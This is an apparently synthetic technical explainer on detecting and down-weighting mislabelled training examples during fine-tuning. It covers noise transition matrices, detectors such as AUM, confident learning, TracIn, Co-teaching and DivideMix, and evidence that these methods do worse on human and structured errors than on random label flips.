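# Detecting and down-weighting mislabelled training examples during fine-tuning: how the methods are tested and where they fail

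## How wrong labels are found, down-weighted and simulated

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels, or wrong target answers, in a model's training data. It is a common problem in fine-tuning, where developers take a model that has already learned general patterns from a very large dataset and train it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, such as a review with its star rating, an instruction with a good reply, or a mathematics problem with a worked solution. Crowd workers, search engines and hand-written rules supply these outputs, and all of them make mistakes. The noise rate is the share of training examples whose label is wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), cites noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets.

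Rereading every example is slow and expensive, so researchers have built sample-selection methods that look for mislabelled examples automatically. These methods score each example by how likely its label is to be wrong, and the developer then drops the most suspicious examples or reduces their influence on training. To test a method, researchers usually replace some labels in a clean dataset with wrong ones, then measure how many the method finds and how well the resulting model performs. The results depend heavily on details of the test, such as the kind of errors introduced and when during training the examples are scored.

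### What a wrong label does to training

Training lowers a loss, a number for how far the model's output is from the target. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the model gives probability $p(\tilde y \mid x)$ to the observed label $\tilde y$ of an input $x$, the loss on that example is

$$\ell(x,\tilde y) = -\log p(\tilde y \mid x).$$

This is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. At each step, training takes a small batch $B$ of examples and moves the model's parameters $\theta$ a little, at a learning rate $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the average loss on the batch:

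$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \Big( \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in B} \ell(x,\tilde y) \Big).$$

Right and wrong labels enter this rule in exactly the same way.

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) found an Amazon review that begins "Excellent read, could not put it down!" but has a one-star rating. Suppose there are only two classes, one star and five stars, and a half-trained classifier gives five stars a probability of 0.95. The cross-entropy loss would be 0.05 if the label were five stars, but it is 3.0 with the one-star label. The gradient at the model's output is the difference between the predicted probability and the target, so its size is 0.95 with the wrong label, nineteen times the 0.05 it would be with the right one, and it moves the prediction in the wrong direction. Part of the update affects words that this review shares with other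 enthusiastic reviews, so predictions for those reviews get worse too.

A large network can also memorise the one bad example, fitting it through some accident of its wording. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed 10% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network they trained on these labels reproduced 99.6% of them, including nearly all the wrong ones. It classified 87.0% of test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for a network trained on the original labels.

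Worked answers behave somewhat differently. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on an answer is usually the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens. Suppose pens cost $2 for three and the question is the price of twelve. A wrong solution in the training data runs: twelve pens make four groups of three, four times two is six, so the pens cost $6. The mistake sits in a single token, the first "six". The final $6 follows naturally from it, so the model may well find the last step quite probable. If the solution has twenty tokens, and the model gives 0.9 to nineteen of them and 0.01 to the mistaken one, the average loss is 0.33. A correct solution in unusual wording, with 0.7 on every token, has an average loss of 0.36 and looks slightly more suspicious than the wrong one. (The numbers are invented, but the dilution is a plain consequence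 of averaging.)

### Kinds of noise and the transition matrix

In the simplest case, an example is mislabelled when its label differs from the true class, but some inputs have no single true class. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, imagine an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and ask whether the rarer label is an error. They adopt the convention that a label is wrong when its true probability, given the input, is below a chosen threshold. Experimenters who corrupt clean data don't have to answer this question, because they know which labels they changed.

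Researchers describe the process that produces wrong labels with a noise transition matrix $T(x)$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an input $x$ whose true class is $i$ carries the label $j$:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i,\, x).$$

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the chances of a right label. (Some authors swap rows and columns.)

Random flips, also called symmetric or uniform noise, are the simplest kind. The matrix is the same for every input, and with $c$ classes and noise rate $\tau$ it has $1-\tau$ on the diagonal and $\tau/(c-1)$ everywhere else. In class-dependent noise the matrix is still the same for every input, but some confusions are likelier than others. Take three classes of review, in the order negative, neutral, positive, and a noise rate of 30%. Random flips give the matrix on the left. The matrix on the right is a class-dependent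 one, in which labellers confuse only neighbouring classes:

$$
T_{\text{random}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.15&0.15\\0.15&0.70&0.15\\0.15&0.15&0.70\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
T_{\text{class}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25&0\\0.20&0.60&0.20\\0&0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}
$$

If the three classes are equally common, both matrices make 30% of the labels wrong. In the class-dependent case, however, negative reviews are never labelled positive, and the noise affects the neutral class most.

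An extreme version, pair noise, sends all of a class's wrong labels to one other class. The correct label then has a much smaller lead over the most common wrong one, as Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Co-teaching* with a five-class example. Under pair noise at a rate of 45%, 55% of a class's labels are correct and 45% name the same wrong class, a lead of ten points. Under random flips at a rate of 50%, half the labels are still correct and each wrong class gets only 12.5%, a lead of 37.5 points. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a dataset is. Recipes also define the rate differently. George and colleagues redraw each label with probability 30%, choosing uniformly from all the classes, including the original one, so on a two-class dataset only about 15% of the labels change.

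In instance-dependent noise, the matrix varies with the input. Hand-written labelling rules are a typical source, and human annotators' mistakes also tend to depend on the input. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, cite a rule that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. If that were the only rule in use, a negative review calling a film "anything but pleasant" would always be labelled "positive", so its row of $T(x)$ would be $(0, 0, 1)$. A model can learn such an error as easily as it learns the task, since the word predicts the label. Noise with a learnable pattern is called structured noise, which also includes class-dependent noise.

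### Why the loss carries a signal

Detectors rely on networks taking longer to fit wrong labels than right ones. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, explain this with a photograph of a bird labelled "dog". Updates from the photograph push the network towards "dog", but the many more updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird" for any image that looks like one. The network can fit the label "dog" only by learning something peculiar to that photograph, which takes longer, so the photograph's loss stays high for a while.

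Andi Han, Wei Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this account for a simplified case in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. Each input belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has two patches. One patch holds a fixed pattern multiplied by the true class, and the other holds random background unrelated to the class. Each label flips with a fixed probability below one half. The model is a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent from small random weights.

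During training the weights take up an amount $\gamma$ of the shared pattern and, for each training example $i$, an amount $\rho_i$ of that example's own background. Let $f(x_i)$ be the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The product $\tilde y_i f(x_i)$ is then positive when the prediction agrees with the observed label. Averaged over the network's units, and up to a small error,

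$$
\tilde y_i f(x_i) \approx \begin{cases} \gamma + \rho_i & \text{if the label is right,}\\ \rho_i - \gamma & \text{if the label is wrong.}\end{cases}
$$

In Stage I the pattern dominates because correctly labelled examples are in the majority and all increase $\gamma$, whereas $\rho_i$ grows only through example $i$. At the end of this stage $\gamma$ exceeds every $\rho_i$, so the network's predictions match all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\tilde y f})$, which equals $\log 2$, about 0.69, when $\tilde y f = 0$. A cut-off at $\log 2$ therefore separates the correctly labelled examples from the mislabelled ones perfectly.

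Stage II undoes the separation. The correctly labelled examples now have small losses and therefore small gradients, so the wrongly labelled ones come to dominate the updates. For a fixed fraction of the wrongly labelled examples, $\rho_i$ overtakes $\gamma$, and the network memorises their labels. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities. This bound depends partly on the set-up, because the test inputs reuse backgrounds from the training set by design.

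The proof makes two strong assumptions: that the number of input dimensions grows faster than the square of the number of examples, and that the strength of the pattern has a particular relation to the background. Nobody can compute when Stage I ends for a real dataset, so *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* recommends using the peak of validation accuracy instead. The paper reports the same order of events in a standard image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped, where accuracy on the flipped examples first fell, then climbed to 100%. It states that the analysis covers only random flips. Under a rule like the one about "pleasant", the wrong labels share a pattern, and the proof does not rule out the network learning it in Stage I. The analysis also does not consider pretrained weights, which fine-tuning starts from.

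### The standard detectors

George and colleagues observe that most detectors train a model on the noisy data, measure something about each example, sometimes across several models or points in training, and combine the results into one number per example. The methods below differ mainly in what they measure and when.

The simplest score is the loss $-\log p(\tilde y \mid x)$ after some amount of training. A high loss suggests the label may be wrong. Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest losses and treats their labels as correct.

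The area under the margin, or AUM, is the method of Pleiss and colleagues. The margin of an example is the model's raw output (logit) $z$ for the observed label minus its largest logit for any other class. AUM averages the margin over $T$ passes through the data (epochs):

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,\tilde y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^{(t)}_{\tilde y}(x)-\max_{k\neq \tilde y} z^{(t)}_{k}(x)\Big).$$

The bird mislabelled as a dog has a low or negative AUM, because its "bird" logit is larger than its "dog" logit for most of training. Averaging the margin over epochs helps separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one example of each kind, the two curves crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. The method stops training before the learning rate first drops, to finish measuring before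 the network memorises much.

Confident learning, from Northcutt and colleagues, works on predicted probabilities for examples that the model did not train on. Cross-validation supplies these: split the data into parts, train on all but one, predict the one left out, and repeat. For each class $j$, the method computes the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the examples labelled $j$:

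$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_{\tilde y = j}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\tilde y=j}} \hat p(\tilde y = j \mid x).$$

An example labelled $i$ is counted as truly belonging to class $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches the threshold $t_j$. If several classes pass, the example is assigned to the one with the highest probability. Suppose the average for "positive", which serves as its threshold, is 0.8. A review labelled "negative" to which the model gives 0.9 for "positive" is then counted as a positive review with a wrong label. A table of these counts, called the confident joint, is used to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. Because every class has its own average, a model that is overconfident about one class does not cause examples from all the others to be counted in it. The theory behind the method assumes class-dependent noise, so the method has no guarantee when errors depend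 on the input.

TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues, measures how much training on one example $z$ lowers the loss on another, $z'$. Let $g_i(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the $i$-th of $k$ saved copies (checkpoints) of the model, and $\eta_i$ the learning rate at that point. TracIn takes the dot product of the two examples' gradients at each checkpoint and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\eta_1\,g_1(z)\cdot g_1(z')+\dots+\eta_k\,g_k(z)\cdot g_k(z').$$

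Setting $z'=z$ gives an example's self-influence, $\sum_i \eta_i \lVert g_i(z)\rVert^2$, which can be used to look for wrong labels. It is large when the model learns an example's label mostly from that example itself, as with an outlier. Different checkpoints reveal different wrong labels, which is a good reason to sum over several. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 30th epoch revealed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th more of the mislabelled trucks.

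Co-teaching does its selecting during training and produces no separate list of suspects. Two networks with different starting weights train side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other, which updates on them. The share of the batch that they keep in epoch $T$ is

$$R(T) = 1-\tau\cdot\min(T/T_k,\,1),$$

with $T_k = 10$ in the experiments of Han and colleagues and $\tau$ equal to the noise rate. At a noise rate of 45%, the networks start with whole batches of 128 and from the tenth epoch keep about 70 examples from each. The swap is there because a network that trains on its own selections would reinforce its own mistakes. The two networks make partly different ones. The formula does require the noise rate. The experimenters knew it, having made the noise themselves, whereas a developer with real data has to estimate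 it.

DivideMix, a 2020 method by Li, Socher and Hoi, also starts from the losses but lets the data decide where to divide them. As Pleiss and colleagues describe its core step, it fits a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the losses of all the training examples. The curve with the lower mean stands for right labels. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the two curves and $\mathcal N_1$ and $\mathcal N_2$ their densities, an example with loss $\ell_i$ has a right label with estimated probability

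$$w_i=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N_1(\ell_i)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N_1(\ell_i)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N_2(\ell_i)}.$$

DivideMix then keeps the suspicious inputs, throws away their labels and learns from them as unlabelled data.

Discarding the label is one of several ways to use an example's score. Filtering removes the whole example, and relabelling sends it to a person. Reweighting keeps the example but multiplies its loss by a weight, so that training minimises $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$ over the $N$ examples. Filtering is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1, and it needs a cut-off on the score.

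### The usual test

The standard experiment runs as follows.

1. Take a dataset whose labels are right, or nearly so, and leave its test part untouched.
2. Choose a transition matrix and a noise rate, change the training labels accordingly, and record which ones changed.
3. Train a model on the corrupted data and compute a score for every example.
4. Remove the examples beyond a cut-off, or turn the scores into weights.
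5. Train a fresh model on the result.
6. Test it, and compare it with models trained on all the corrupted data, on the data minus an equal number of random examples, and on the data minus exactly the changed labels.

Co-teaching combines the third, fourth and fifth steps in a single run. Training on every example is a harder baseline to beat than it may look. George and colleagues note that a developer can make an ordinary model fairly robust to wrong labels by restricting its capacity, and a detector has to improve on that.

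The record from the second step makes it possible to measure detection quality directly. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, use the common definitions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{wrong labels flagged}}{\text{all labels flagged}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{wrong labels flagged}}{\text{all wrong labels}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its value depends on whether it is calculated for the wrong labels or the right ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong and a method flags nothing, its F1 is 0 for finding wrong labels but 0.89 for finding right ones.

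Unlike precision and recall, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a good AUC can still have poor precision when wrong labels are rare. For example, suppose a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it flags 160 wrong labels and 40 right ones, a precision of 80%. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong labels and 49 right ones, so precision drops to about 25%, while recall and AUC stay the same.

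Published results often need converting before they can be compared. In a CIFAR-10 test, Pruthi and colleagues relabelled each chosen image with the wrong class that a model trained on the clean data had scored highest, which is more realistic than flipping labels at random. Their method, TracIn, placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the most suspicious fifth of its ranking, while two rival methods placed fewer than half there. That fifth contains 10,000 images, and the dataset had 5,000 wrong labels, so TracIn's recall at that point is a little over 80% and its precision a little over 40%. Deleting the whole fifth would therefore remove more correctly labelled images than mislabelled ones.

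### When detection and accuracy part ways

The other measure is downstream accuracy, the retrained model's accuracy on its test tasks. It usually rises with detection quality, but not always. Suppose a training set of 1,000 reviews has 100 wrong labels, and two detectors each flag 100 reviews. Detector A catches 80 of the wrong labels, and its 20 false alarms are ordinary five-star reviews with many near-copies left in the data. Detector B catches 90, but its ten false alarms are the only correctly labelled sarcastic reviews in the training set. The test set has 1,000 reviews, 50 of them sarcastic.

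| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 80% | 90% |
| Ordinary test reviews right | 880 of 950 | 885 of 950 |
| Sarcastic test reviews right | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Downstream accuracy | 91.5% | 89.5% |

The figures are made up, but the choice of sarcasm is based on a finding by Northcutt and colleagues. Most of the Amazon reviews their method flagged had plausible errors, except for sarcastic reviews.

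In their CIFAR-10 results with 20% class-dependent noise, one variant of confident learning found errors better than another but gave a slightly less accurate model after retraining. Its F1 was 78, against 75 for the other variant. Both had a precision of 67%, but its recall was 93% against 86%. After retraining, the variant with the lower F1 gave an accuracy of 91.1%, against 90.8%. This 0.3-point difference is small, but it is larger than the standard deviations across the ten repeated runs, which were 0.17 and 0.09.

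Removing examples that the experimenters did not corrupt can lower test error. Pleiss and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 and removed the examples that AUM flagged. The retrained network had a test error of 34.5%, compared with 35.5% for a network trained on exactly the uncorrupted examples. They suspect that AUM had also removed ambiguous or mislabelled images already in the dataset. Without any added noise, removing the 13% of CIFAR-100 that AUM flagged reduced the error from 33.0% to 31.8%, while removing the 27% flagged by a method based on cross-validation raised it to 38.2%.

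The same method can also perform very differently when the transition matrix changes. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, removing the examples that AUM flagged gave a test error of 12.5%. When Pleiss and colleagues instead changed 40% of each class's labels to the next class, the error was 41.3%, only slightly better than the 43.7% from training on all the data. They attribute the failure to low recall. If 40% of the birds are labelled "dog", the network predicts roughly 60% "bird" and 40% "dog" for every bird, and the margins of the wrong labels are no longer low enough to fall below AUM's cut-off.

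George and colleagues made the widest comparison of the two measures, training about three million models on 19 text and tabular datasets. Across pairs of detector and dataset, a better AUC correlated only mildly with a lower test loss after filtering. They used linear models and boosted decision trees, with limited tuning of each detector, so the correlation may well differ for fine-tuned networks. They also ran every detector twice on the same training examples, once with randomly flipped labels and once with errors made by labelling rules. Filtering usually worked worse on the rule-made errors, and a detector's performance on random flips showed no clear relation to its performance on rule-made errors.

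## Random flips compared with human errors

Pretrained weights might make a model more resistant to wrong labels than one trained from scratch. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) examined this by fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model, to sort news texts by topic. When 70% of the labels in AG-News, an English dataset with four topics, were flipped at random, test accuracy fell by only about 10%. It fell by up to 35% on a Hausa dataset that had been labelled by keyword rules, where half the labels were wrong. The model's loss on each example was a good way to tell wrong labels from right ones when the errors were random flips, with an AUC above 0.90, but a much weaker one when the errors came from the rules. Co-teaching and three other remedies improved accuracy by less than 4 points with random flips and less than 1.5 points with rule-based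 errors.

A tolerance of 70% is less remarkable than it sounds, because with four topics the right label, at 30%, is still more common than each wrong one, at about 23%. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found, on toy data with two input features, that a network tolerates random flips up to a tipping point set by the number of classes. When the noise depended on the input, the network sometimes failed even at low noise rates.

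The two news datasets, however, differ in size as well as noise. AG-News had 108,000 training texts and the Hausa dataset had 2,045. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding several kinds of noise to the same dataset at the same rates.

### Noise made from annotators' disagreements

Chong, Hong and Manning's main dataset was TweetNLP, which has 1,827 tweets containing 26,435 tokens, each labelled with its part of speech. Seventeen experts supplied the original labels, and crowd workers later labelled the same tokens again. Wherever a worker disagreed with the experts, the worker's label provides a real human error. In one example from their summary for practitioners, *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), two workers labelled the noun "advice" as a verb, apparently confusing it with "advise", whereas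 a random flip might have labelled it an adjective.

Chong and colleagues turn such disagreements into noise in three ways:

- **Dissenting label.** Pick examples at random and replace each final label with one that some annotator gave instead. This imitates imperfect quality control.
- **Dissenting worker.** Pick one worker at random and adopt all of that worker's disagreements with the final labels, then move on to another worker until the noise reaches the target rate. The errors then carry individual habits, such as a rule that the worker misunderstood.
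- **Crowd majority.** Combine the workers' answers by majority vote and adopt the result wherever it differs from the expert label.

If experts label a token a noun and five crowd workers label it verb, verb, verb, noun and adjective, the dissenting-label method may produce "verb" or "adjective", while majority voting always produces "verb". Voting removes most individual mistakes, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that many people make for the same reason.

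Chong and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a later relative of BERT, with label noise from these three methods, as well as random flips and class-dependent noise, each at eight levels from 0 to 20%. They tested each model on both clean and noisy labels. Under random flips and class-dependent noise, accuracy on the clean test labels stayed high even at 20% noise. It did not stay high under human errors, and with the more challenging kinds it fell roughly linearly as the noise rate rose, while accuracy on the noisy test labels appeared to increase.

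### What a noisy test set conceals

Developers can normally measure accuracy only on noisy test labels, because the same annotators label their training and test data. This measurement can be misleading, as two versions of TweetNLP show. One has 5% noise, mostly from dissenting workers, and the other contains every crowd-majority error, about 20% of the labels. Models fine-tuned on the two versions both scored 89.3% on test labels with the same kind of noise as their training labels. On clean test labels, the first model scored 92.8% and the second 82.0%.

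The second model matched 89.3% of the noisy test labels. If 20.5% of those labels are wrong, as in the dataset as a whole, a model that never reproduced an annotator's error could match at most 79.5%. At least 9.8 points of the second model's score must then come from wrong labels it reproduced. It therefore repeated at least 48% of the crowd's errors and was scored as correct each time.

Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, found a similar reversal with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They made instance-dependent noise by training a network on the clean data, finding the pictures it was least certain about and changing their labels to the class it confused them with. At a noise rate of 15%, a new network trained on these labels scored 95% on a noisy validation set and 84% on clean test pictures. With random flips the scores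 were 77% and 90%, so the network with the higher validation score did worse on clean pictures.

Noisy validation data can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Chong and colleagues trained 40 models on a version of the IMDB film reviews with 5% noise and used noisy validation labels to pick one. The model they picked ranked tenth on clean test data, with 94.2% against 95.8% for the best. After correcting the most suspicious validation labels, they picked the fourth-best model, at 95.1%. On Amazon product reviews, the correction slightly hurt. They picked the best model, at 91.0%, with the noisy labels and the fifth-best, at 90.8%, with the corrected ones.

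### Why human errors have ordinary losses

Nothing in the input predicts a random flip, so a model that has learned the task gives the flipped label a very low probability, and the loss is high. A human error usually has a cause in the text, such as a misleading spelling or an ambiguous phrase, and tends to recur wherever that cause does. The model therefore learns the mistake, which lowers its accuracy and makes the loss on the mislabelled examples too small to identify them.

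Chong and colleagues measured the overlap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the losses in one group would have to change to match those in the other. The table gives this distance between the losses of mislabelled and clean examples.

| Kind of error | TweetNLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-dependent noise | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
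| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors | – | 2.67 |

Since the loss is a logarithm, an increase of 5.62 means the label's probability is about 280 times lower, and an increase of 2.33 means it is about 10 times lower. The real IMDB errors resemble the crowd-majority noise far more than they resemble random flips. They may be even closer to clean examples than 2.67 suggests, because crowd workers only checked examples that detectors had flagged, and the detectors would never have flagged an error with a very low loss.

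*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), a later study with matched noise, supports this account. It tests named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. The study used six sets of real labels for the same news sentences, from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model. Each set had a simulated counterpart with class-dependent noise, in which each class was mistaken for each other class as often as in the real labels. A fine-tuned language model scored an average F1 of 74.4 after training on the real noise and 76.9 on the simulated noise, although the simulated sets contained slightly more errors. The model memorised real errors immediately and simulated ones only later. According to the theory in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, training should include a period, Stage I, in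 which the model has learned the task but none of the wrong labels. Real errors seem to shorten or remove that period.

In one of the six sets, however, real noise was easier for the model than simulated noise at nearly the same rate. The real labels came from a combination of hand-written rules and other weak sources, and the model scored 65.9 with them and 63.1 with the simulated version.

### Detecting real errors in reviews

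Detection is harder when losses overlap, but it can still work. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on one part of a dataset and ranked the examples in another part by their loss. A second version averaged the predictions of three such models before computing the loss. They compared both versions with confident learning, which originally used a small text classifier without pretraining.

Crowd workers checked which of the suspect labels in the IMDB and Amazon reviews were real errors, using a procedure based on that of Northcutt and colleagues. Five workers read each review and chose positive, negative, neutral or off-topic. The original label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it, and as an error otherwise. An error was "correctable" if at least three workers chose the same replacement.

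Careless workers make a detector look better under this procedure. Five people choosing among four options at random would confirm a given label only about 10% of the time, so about nine out of ten correct labels would count as errors. Chong and colleagues found signs of such carelessness. Workers spent an average of about five seconds on each review, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.13 on IMDB and 0.01 on Amazon.

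The repaired procedure screened workers with four unambiguous questions and checked them during the work with hidden questions whose answers were known. It recruited only experienced workers in six English-speaking countries and aimed to pay them $10 an hour. Kappa rose to 0.46 on IMDB and 0.56 on Amazon. Experts who labelled 100 reviews without seeing the workers' answers agreed with 52 of the old verdicts and 72 of the new ones.

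The repair lowered the measured precision of confident learning considerably. Among the same 1,310 suspects from IMDB, the share that counted as errors fell from 55% to 41%. For 1,000 suspects from Amazon it fell from 73% to 51%. When the language-model detectors each named the same number of suspects, workers using the new procedure confirmed far more of them:

| Share of suspects confirmed as errors | IMDB | Amazon |
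|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, small classifier | 41% | 51% |
| Loss of one fine-tuned model | 68% | 64% |
| Average of three fine-tuned models | 69% | 66% |

Most of the gain comes from the pretrained model. Applying confident learning to the three fine-tuned models' predictions flagged almost the same IMDB reviews as ranking the reviews by loss. But the figures depend on a generous definition of an error. At least three workers agreed on a replacement label for only 328 of the 909 IMDB reviews confirmed as errors for the three-model detector. Many of the others are probably mixed reviews with no clear label.

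TweetNLP gives a cleaner measure because the experts' labels identify every error. The figures here assume that a developer checks as many tokens as there are wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal. At 5% noise, mostly from dissenting workers, the three-model detector found 66% of the errors and confident learning found 36%. On the crowd-majority version, they found 48% and 44%, respectively. Wrong labels are four times as common in that version, which should make them easier to find, but the three-model detector did worse and its lead shrank from 30 percentage points to 4.

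Detectors for image data show a similar drop. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) also checked as many examples as there were wrong labels. Ranking examples by their loss in the last epoch missed 9% of the errors when 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were randomly flipped. It missed 34% on a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, 32% on Clothing1M (clothing photographs) and 44% on Food-101N (food photographs). These three datasets had different noise rates from the random-flip test, and the Clothing1M and Food-101N tests also used different images and networks, so the kind of noise may not explain the whole gap.

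### Equal noise rates, different errors

Experiments with human errors require at least two annotations per example, and experimenters can't set the number of errors because it depends on the annotators. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) proposed using models as annotators instead, in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*. They split a clean dataset in two, trained 10 to 20 "rater" models on one half and had them label the other. Shorter training or a different learning rate makes the raters worse, which adds noise. Each example in the final dataset gets its label from one rater chosen at random.

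Gu and colleagues then made a second version of each dataset, with labels flipped at random at the same noise rate, and trained a ResNet50 on each version. The table shows some of their results on clean test images. PatchCamelyon consists of microscope images of lymph nodes, with or without tumour tissue.

| Dataset and noise rate | Plain training: rater errors | Plain training: random flips | Co-teaching: rater errors | Co-teaching: random flips |
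|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (2 classes), 23% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Cats vs Dogs (2 classes), 20% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 19% | 78.4% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 43% | 46.7% | 29.9% | 49.2% | 39.2% |

Rater errors did more damage than random flips in the two-class tasks and much less in CIFAR-100. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes raters make. With two classes, raters mislabel ambiguous images near the class boundary, where correct labels matter most. With a hundred classes, they mostly confuse similar classes, such as two mammals, while a random flip may label a mammal as a vehicle.

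The type of label error affected Co-teaching's benefit more consistently on the two CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 19% noise, Co-teaching added 13.3 points under random flips and 3.2 under rater errors. On CIFAR-100 at 43% noise, it added 9.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. Testing only on random flips would therefore have overstated the improvement on rater errors by a factor of about four.

### Errors caused by damaged inputs

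Co-teaching still helped a little in these tests. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, found structured noise under which it does serious harm. Gu and colleagues control the noise by making raters worse. Islam and colleagues keep the raters fixed and make the inputs harder to recognise:

1. Take a clean example and damage it in a chosen way, such as blurring an image, at a chosen severity.
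2. Give the damaged version to a small pool of different models, called voters, and record their predictions.
3. Draw one voter at random and use its prediction as the label.
4. Attach this label to either the original input or the damaged one, and train on the result.

Heavy pixel noise can make a bird resemble a frog in vegetation, and specks of noise can close the gaps in a handwritten 5 so that it looks like an 8. The benchmark has 90 settings: 45 for CIFAR-10, 30 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 15 for Adult, a table of census records. In Adult, the damage consists of missing or distorted values. An optional "clean start" keeps only examples that every voter classifies correctly before the damage.

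Islam and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 only, alongside the rater-made datasets of Gu and colleagues. These are some of the accuracies on clean test images after training on undamaged images with noisy labels:

| Source of the noise | Noise rate | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater models | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
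| Rater models | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At a noise rate of about 19%, the source of the noise hardly matters. Near 48%, when the noise comes from damaged images, plain training loses only a few points, DivideMix loses about 12, and Co-teaching loses more than 20 and falls well below plain training. The evidence on DivideMix is weaker, because in these experiments it trailed plain training even on rater errors, by 15 points at a noise rate of only 10.8%. It may have been poorly suited to this set-up.

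The failure does not come from stronger dependence on the input. Islam and colleagues measure this dependence by how much the voters' average label distribution $\bar p_i$ for an example differs from the mean distribution $\bar p_{y_i}$ for its true class:

$$\mathrm{nth}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \bar p_i-\bar p_{y_i}\rVert^2.$$

This is zero for class-dependent noise. It was 0.152 for the high-noise rater dataset and 0.140 for reduced contrast, where Co-teaching did 23 points worse.

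A better explanation is that damaged images from many classes end up with the same wrong label. Under Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so the share must have reached about 32%. In the high-noise rater dataset, the largest rise was 8 points, for "truck". In the Gaussian case, a network that had learned only how common each label is would give "frog" a loss of 1.1 and the other labels an average of about 2.6. Small-loss selection would therefore start by keeping the frog labels, three-quarters of which are wrong, and each round of training on them would lower their losses further.

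Training on the damaged images can worsen results, because the wrong label may now fit what the image shows. With reduced contrast, Co-teaching dropped from 42.8% to 22.1% and DivideMix from 45.2% to 22.3%, while plain training still reached 51.4%. With Gaussian noise, training on the damaged images made little difference. Co-teaching gave similar results in the clean-start version, so images that were already ambiguous before the damage did not cause the drop.

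### Noise from models and the detectors that resemble them

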